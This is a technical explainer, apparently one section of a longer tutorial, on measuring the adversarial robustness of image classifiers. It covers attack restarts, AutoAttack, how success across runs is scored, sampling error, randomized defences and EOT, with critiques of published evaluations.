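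Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts with nine targeted runs for APGD and FAB. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD was stronger on 35 of 36 networks and targeted FAB on 29 of 32. For APGD, targeting gained 1.1 points on Carmon and colleagues' network, 4.3 on an ImageNet network and 11.7 on the feature scattering network. The targeted runs had an advantage, with 900 steps against 500, but MultiTargeted also beat plain PGD on CIFAR-10 when Gowal and colleagues gave the attacks equal compute. On MNIST, the untargeted restarts were usually stronger, by up to 1.4 points for APGD. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted versions because Square Attack beats both on MNIST.

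The formula predicts the number of gradient evaluations in AutoAttack well. On Carmon and colleagues' network, 5,953 images survive the attack, and at 1,900 gradient evaluations per image the total is 11.3 million. Liu and colleagues counted 11.7 million backward passes.

On 19 of 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, targeted APGD alone, with 900 gradient evaluations, brought accuracy to within 0.3 percentage points of the figure from the full AutoAttack package. On Carmon and colleagues' network, the other three attacks broke only one additional image. On the remaining six networks, they lowered accuracy by a further 0.65 to 4.26 points. Some of those six were trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation or sensible adversarial training, where misleading gradients are a known problem. An evaluator can therefore use targeted APGD alone to compare many versions of an ordinary adversarially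 trained model, but needs the full package for the final figure and for any unfamiliar type of defence.

Even the full AutoAttack sometimes needs more restarts. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation has discontinuous outputs, which make its gradients unreliable. Its accuracy was 18.50% under standard AutoAttack and 20.44% under Square Attack alone. With 10 restarts of 10,000 queries, which took 20 times the compute, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

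RobustBench bases its rankings on AutoAttack, so a typical result on its leaderboard uses one starting point for each combination of attack and target class. Developers of a defence can add their own attacks that exploit its particular weaknesses.

### Dropping the inputs that look hardest

All the allocations so far give every surviving image the same compute. Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack instead concentrates it on the images that seem closest to being misclassified. Before each restart, it sorts the images by margin loss and skips those with the lowest values. The share it skips grows by ten percentage points with every restart, up to 90%, and then more slowly to 97%. Meanwhile, the length of the runs grows from 25 steps to 50, in increments of five. Over the first ten restarts, skipping reduces the steps per surviving image from 425 to an average of 210, not counting the steps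 that choose the starting point.

The rule uses an image's loss to judge how hard the image is to break. Liu and colleagues attacked five defended networks with 2,000 steps per image and called the images that broke easy and the rest hard. They then repeated the attack and tracked where the easy images ranked by loss. The example they describe was in the top 60% after 100 steps and rose to the top 5% or even the top 0.1% with more steps. The attack therefore skips few images at first and many later, when the ranking is more reliable.

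The skipping rule is only one part of the attack, which also uses adaptive ODI directions. The full attack lowered robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 47 networks, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes and less than a fifth of the backward passes. On Carmon and colleagues' network, it reached 59.42% with 2.0 million backward passes, while AutoAttack reached 59.53% with 11.7 million. The difference in forward passes was much smaller on the four defences with the most misleading gradients, where AutoAttack made 1.4 to 2.7 times as many.

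Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of the skipping rule separately by adding it to PGD that already used adaptive directions, with an average of 500 steps per image. The rule lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.14 percentage points on three ordinary defences and by 1.4 points on feature scattering.

Skipping can also hide a vulnerable image. A low loss after a failed run may mean that the image is robust, or that the run ended at a poor local maximum. In the V-shaped example, a run that starts on the wrong side ends with a margin loss of −0.5, although the other side contains an error. If that image ranks low enough, it gets no second start. The upper limit on p for an image skipped after one failure is still 95%, even if the evaluation includes dozens of restarts.

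## Reporting restarts and checking someone else's evaluation

"20 restarts" can mean several things in a report. One attack may skip the images that look hardest, so that some images get 20 starts and others only one. Another evaluation may run 20 starts on every image and average the results. A reader can check the claim only if the report states how many starts each image got and how the results were combined.

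| Item | What to state | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Steps per run, step size and any schedule | Whether a run can cross the perturbation ball |
| Restarts | Runs per surviving input, and any rule for skipping inputs | How small p could still be after all the failures |
| Starts | The distribution, and whether each run has its own random seed | Whether the restarts really differ |
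| Loss | Surrogate loss and target classes | Whether a poor loss is limiting the attack |
| Scoring | Whether one successful run breaks an input, or the figure is an average over runs | Whether the figure counts every success |
| Test inputs | How many, and how the evaluator chose them | The sampling error |
| Curve | Robust accuracy after several restart counts, such as 1, 10 and 100 | Whether accuracy is still falling |

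Two sentences are enough to report all of this, for example: "We ran PGD with the margin loss on all 10,000 test images for 100 steps of 2/255, once from the clean image and 99 times from independent uniform starts, and counted an image as broken if any run broke it. Robust accuracy was 53.9% after 1 run, 53.2% after 10 and 52.9% after 100."

Reports that give an attack success rate should also say which inputs the rate covers. If a model classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly and the attack succeeds on 20% of those correctly classified images, robust accuracy is 72%, not 80%.

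### Averaging over runs

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, compared image models with and without differential attention, a component that subtracts one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant detail. In their main results, they averaged PGD's success rate over several runs. In an appendix, they repeated the attack with three random starts per input. Success rates rose on all four datasets, and the models with differential attention were still more vulnerable at small perturbations.

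The two scoring rules predict the rise. If three independent runs each break an input with probability 0.5, the model's expected score on that input is 50% under averaging and 12.5% under the any-success rule.

In the invented test set of 1,000 inputs, three runs give an expected robust accuracy of 63.4% if the evaluator averages them and 58.4% if the evaluator counts an input as broken when any run succeeds. Both methods use the same compute. After 1,000 runs, the average would still be 63.4%, while the second figure would be 51.5%. Averaging more runs makes the figure more stable but no closer to the true robust accuracy of 50%.

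A reader cannot calculate the any-success accuracy from the accuracy after each run, or the reverse. If three runs each leave 60% accuracy, the any-success accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how many of the same images the runs break.

The check by Takahashi and colleagues therefore supports their ranking of the models better than it supports any particular success rate. They show the new results only as plots and do not give PGD's step count or step size. Three restarts are also too few to settle a close ranking, since running far more restarts reversed the order of two defences in the logit-pairing experiments.

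Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend scoring each image the same way when an evaluator runs several different attacks.

### The sampling error of a subset

Long restart experiments often use only part of the test set. If the model has robust accuracy a on n randomly chosen inputs, the standard error is

√( a(1 − a) / n )

For a = 53% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. The standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 11 points with 20.

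The error is much smaller when the evaluator compares two attacks on the same images. If 530 of 1,000 images survive 10 restarts and 520 survive 100, the 1.0-point fall has a standard error of only about 0.3 points, because the 990 images whose result did not change add almost nothing to it. A subset of 1,000 images can therefore show that accuracy is still falling, even though it measures accuracy itself imprecisely.

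An evaluator with limited compute can run 10 restarts on the full test set and 100 on a subset, measure how much robust accuracy on the subset falls between 10 and 100 restarts, and subtract that drop from the full-set figure. The result is an estimate rather than an upper bound, so the report should give both it and the unadjusted figure.

### Signs that a figure is too high

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated 13 published defences and found that each was less accurate than claimed. One defence trained several networks to make diverse predictions. Its developers had tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 with several similar attacks, each taking 10 steps of size ε/10. Together, these steps can move a pixel value by at most ε, which is half the width of the ball.

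| Change to the attack, each added to the last | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with the original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the survivors, with five repetitions | 0% |

Most of the drop came from the step size and the step count, which a reader could have questioned from the settings alone. If the developers had added restarts to the original attack, each restart would also have been too short.

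Other signs appear only in the results:

| Sign | Likely reason | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy still falls between R and 10R restarts | Many survivors have a small p | Ten times as many restarts on the survivors, and a targeted loss |
| Many of the inputs that broke did so in only one run | The next R runs will probably break about as many again | More restarts, with output-diversified starts for some of them |
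| A new step size changes accuracy by more than the restarts did | The attack was poorly tuned | A search over step sizes and step counts, then the restarts again |
| A different start method breaks inputs that had survived | The original starts rarely lead to those errors | Both methods on all survivors, pooling the successes |
| Restarts change nothing at all | The runs may share a seed, or the loss may give no useful gradient | A check that the starts differ, then a different loss |

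Like the Good–Turing estimate, the second sign requires the evaluator to keep attacking inputs that have already broken. If the attack stops on each input at its first success, the evaluator can instead count the inputs that broke in the second half of the restarts.

Some reported accuracies are impossible, whatever the attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker can use a perturbation of that size to turn every image the same uniform grey, so the model must give them all the same label. If there are ten equally common classes, that label is right for only 10% of the images. A targeted attack lowered the defence's accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to 5%.

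They also found a fault in the evaluation of a speech recognition defence, because the attack it used sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so this test is a quick way to find bugs in attack code.

No list of signs is complete, because a developer can build a defence that resists a given attack without being robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack was tested on four of the 13 defences they studied, and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. They therefore ask evaluators to design an attack for each defence and to use the standard attacks as a sanity check.

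### Models that answer randomly

The any-success rule assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose instead that a model adds fresh random noise at each query and misclassifies a certain unaltered image 1% of the time. If someone submits that image 100 times, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

although nobody has attacked the model. The restart loop checks the label after every step, so a 100×10 attack makes about 1,000 queries. At a 1% error rate, it would report the image as broken with a probability of 99.996%. Robust accuracy measured this way depends mostly on the number of queries.

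Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, avoid the problem by using expected accuracy, the probability that the model answers correctly at a given point. They call a perturbation adversarial only if it lowers that probability. The image in the example has an expected accuracy of 0.99 before any attack. Its robust accuracy is the lowest expected accuracy anywhere in the ball, a number from 0 to 1.

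An evaluator usually has to estimate expected accuracy from repeated queries, and picking the worst of many estimates biases the result. Suppose 100 runs end at points that all have a true error rate of 1%, and the evaluator queries each point 20 times. There is an 82% chance that at least one point will have a measured error rate of 10% or more. The evaluator should therefore choose the worst point with one set of queries and measure its error rate with a new set.

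Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, add noise to a network's internal features and take a majority vote over 100 noise draws. They suggest drawing the 100 noise vectors once and reusing them for every query, so that the same image always gets the same answer and the ordinary restart loop works unchanged. When generating training examples, they also keep one noise draw through all ten attack steps, so that every step maximizes the same function.

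Fixed noise vectors become part of the model, so the evaluator has to assume that the attacker knows them. If the deployed system draws fresh noise, an evaluation with fixed noise tests a different model, and a perturbation that fools the model under fixed noise may fail under new draws.

The alternative is to keep the model random and use expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step of the attack, EOT computes the gradient at the same point for several noise draws and follows the mean. With 20 draws, a 100×10 attack takes 20,000 gradient evaluations per surviving input instead of 1,000.

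In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced a defence of the same name that shows why this can be worth the compute. It deletes random pixels from each image and reconstructs the image before classifying it, choosing new pixels at every query. They tested an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10 with 100-step runs and counted an image as correct only if no run fooled the network.

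| Restarts | ME-Net | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| 20 | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| 50 | 44.8% | 41.7% |

ME-Net's accuracy fell by 3.9 points between 10 and 50 restarts, more than twice the drop for ordinary adversarial training. The extra runs may have found better perturbations, or they may have given the random deletions more chances to cause an error. The curve doesn't show which happened, but accuracy was clearly still falling.

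When Tramèr and colleagues added EOT to the attack, accuracy fell to 15% for the version of ME-Net without adversarial training. They also found the adversarially trained version less robust than adversarial training alone, so ME-Net's apparent lead of 3.1 points after 50 restarts was an artefact of the attack.

They had a similar result with Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other random images and averages the predictions. Its developers had run several ordinary attacks and averaged the finished adversarial examples. Averaging the gradients at every step instead lowered accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% accuracy of the same kind of model without the defence.

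EOT did not strengthen the attack on the network of Addepalli and colleagues. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.0% under PGD with one draw and 54.6% with 100 draws. The network can decline to classify an image when its votes are too divided. In the results where it classifies every image, all the CIFAR-10 figures are multiples of 0.1 and all the CIFAR-100 figures are multiples of 0.04, as they would be with 1,000 and 2,500 images, the sizes of the held-out validation sets. The gap of 0.6 points is therefore probably six images.

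Their restart test looks equally reassuring, with accuracy of 54.61% after one run of 100 steps and 54.57% after ten runs. For a comparison network trained with AWP, accuracy was 53.92% both times, so the nine extra runs apparently broke no more images. That would be unusual, and the runs may have shared starting points or the evaluators may have averaged their results. Six attacks combined lowered accuracy to 51.00% for the first network and 49.80% for the AWP network, so the restart figures were 3.6 and 4.1 points too high.

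Averaging the loss can also make an attack on a randomized ensemble fail. Such an ensemble holds several classifiers and picks one at random for each query. The usual attack, adaptive PGD, tries to maximize the expected loss, which the evaluator can compute exactly because there are only a few classifiers. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this attack can miss an adversarial perturbation even when all the classifiers are linear.

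Suppose an ensemble picks one of two classifiers with equal probability. The attacker chooses a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.2. The first classifier is right as long as δ₁ < 1, and the second as long as δ₂ < 1.

| Perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) | First classifier | Second classifier | Expected cross-entropy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | right | right | 0.31 | 100% |
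| (0.85, 0.85) | right | right | 0.62 | 100% |
| (1.2, 0) | wrong | right | 0.56 | 50% |

The expected loss is highest at (0.85, 0.85), a compromise between the two classifiers that fools neither. Runs from every start end there, so restarts do not fix the error, which is in the loss itself.

Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble picks most often. It adjusts the perturbation to fool that classifier and keeps the change unless expected accuracy rises. In the example, it reaches (1.2, 0) in its first update. Under adaptive PGD, ensembles of two networks on CIFAR-10 had seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC, they were less robust than the single network for all five network designs they tested. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions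 under which randomized ensembles can still help.

### Recent tools and papers

Software makes the any-success rule easy to apply, but evaluators still need to check what the software computes. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the Python attack library SecML-Torch, runs PGD three times from random starts on 20 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 steps per run and ε = 4/255. It then combines the runs using the library's built-in measures of accuracy and success rate.

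The text describes a robust model from RobustBench, but the code loads an ordinary ResNet-20. Every run leaves 0% accuracy, so the example cannot show any effect of restarts. It also cannot show how the built-in measures combine runs, because averaging and the any-success rule both give 0%. An evaluator can test how they combine runs by feeding in two made-up runs that break different images.

For each image, the tutorial's last step keeps the perturbed version with the highest cross-entropy loss, then measures accuracy on those versions. On a harder model, this can discard a successful attack and keep a failed one, because a correctly classified version can have a higher cross-entropy loss than a misclassified one. Selecting by the margin loss would avoid this.

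In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) use a similar margin, computed from probabilities, to select points, so they never lose a success this way. They study attacks that limit the total change across an image's pixels, and compare their method with three others on ten robust models. Every attack uses 50 steps and one restart unless they state otherwise.

Much of their reporting is careful. They attack the same images with every method, count forward and backward passes, and give confidence intervals for the paired differences. On ImageNet, they use 1,000 correctly classified images per model, and their method leads by 7.8 to 17.7 points, far more than the sampling error. They also acknowledge that they did not try much more compute and that a specialized attack remains stronger than theirs.

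Their results with one restart show which attack does best in a single short run, but not whether the other methods would catch up after 20 restarts. A restart curve for each method, even on a few hundred of the same images, would help answer that. The share of images that survive the attacks is also only a loose upper bound on each model's robust accuracy.
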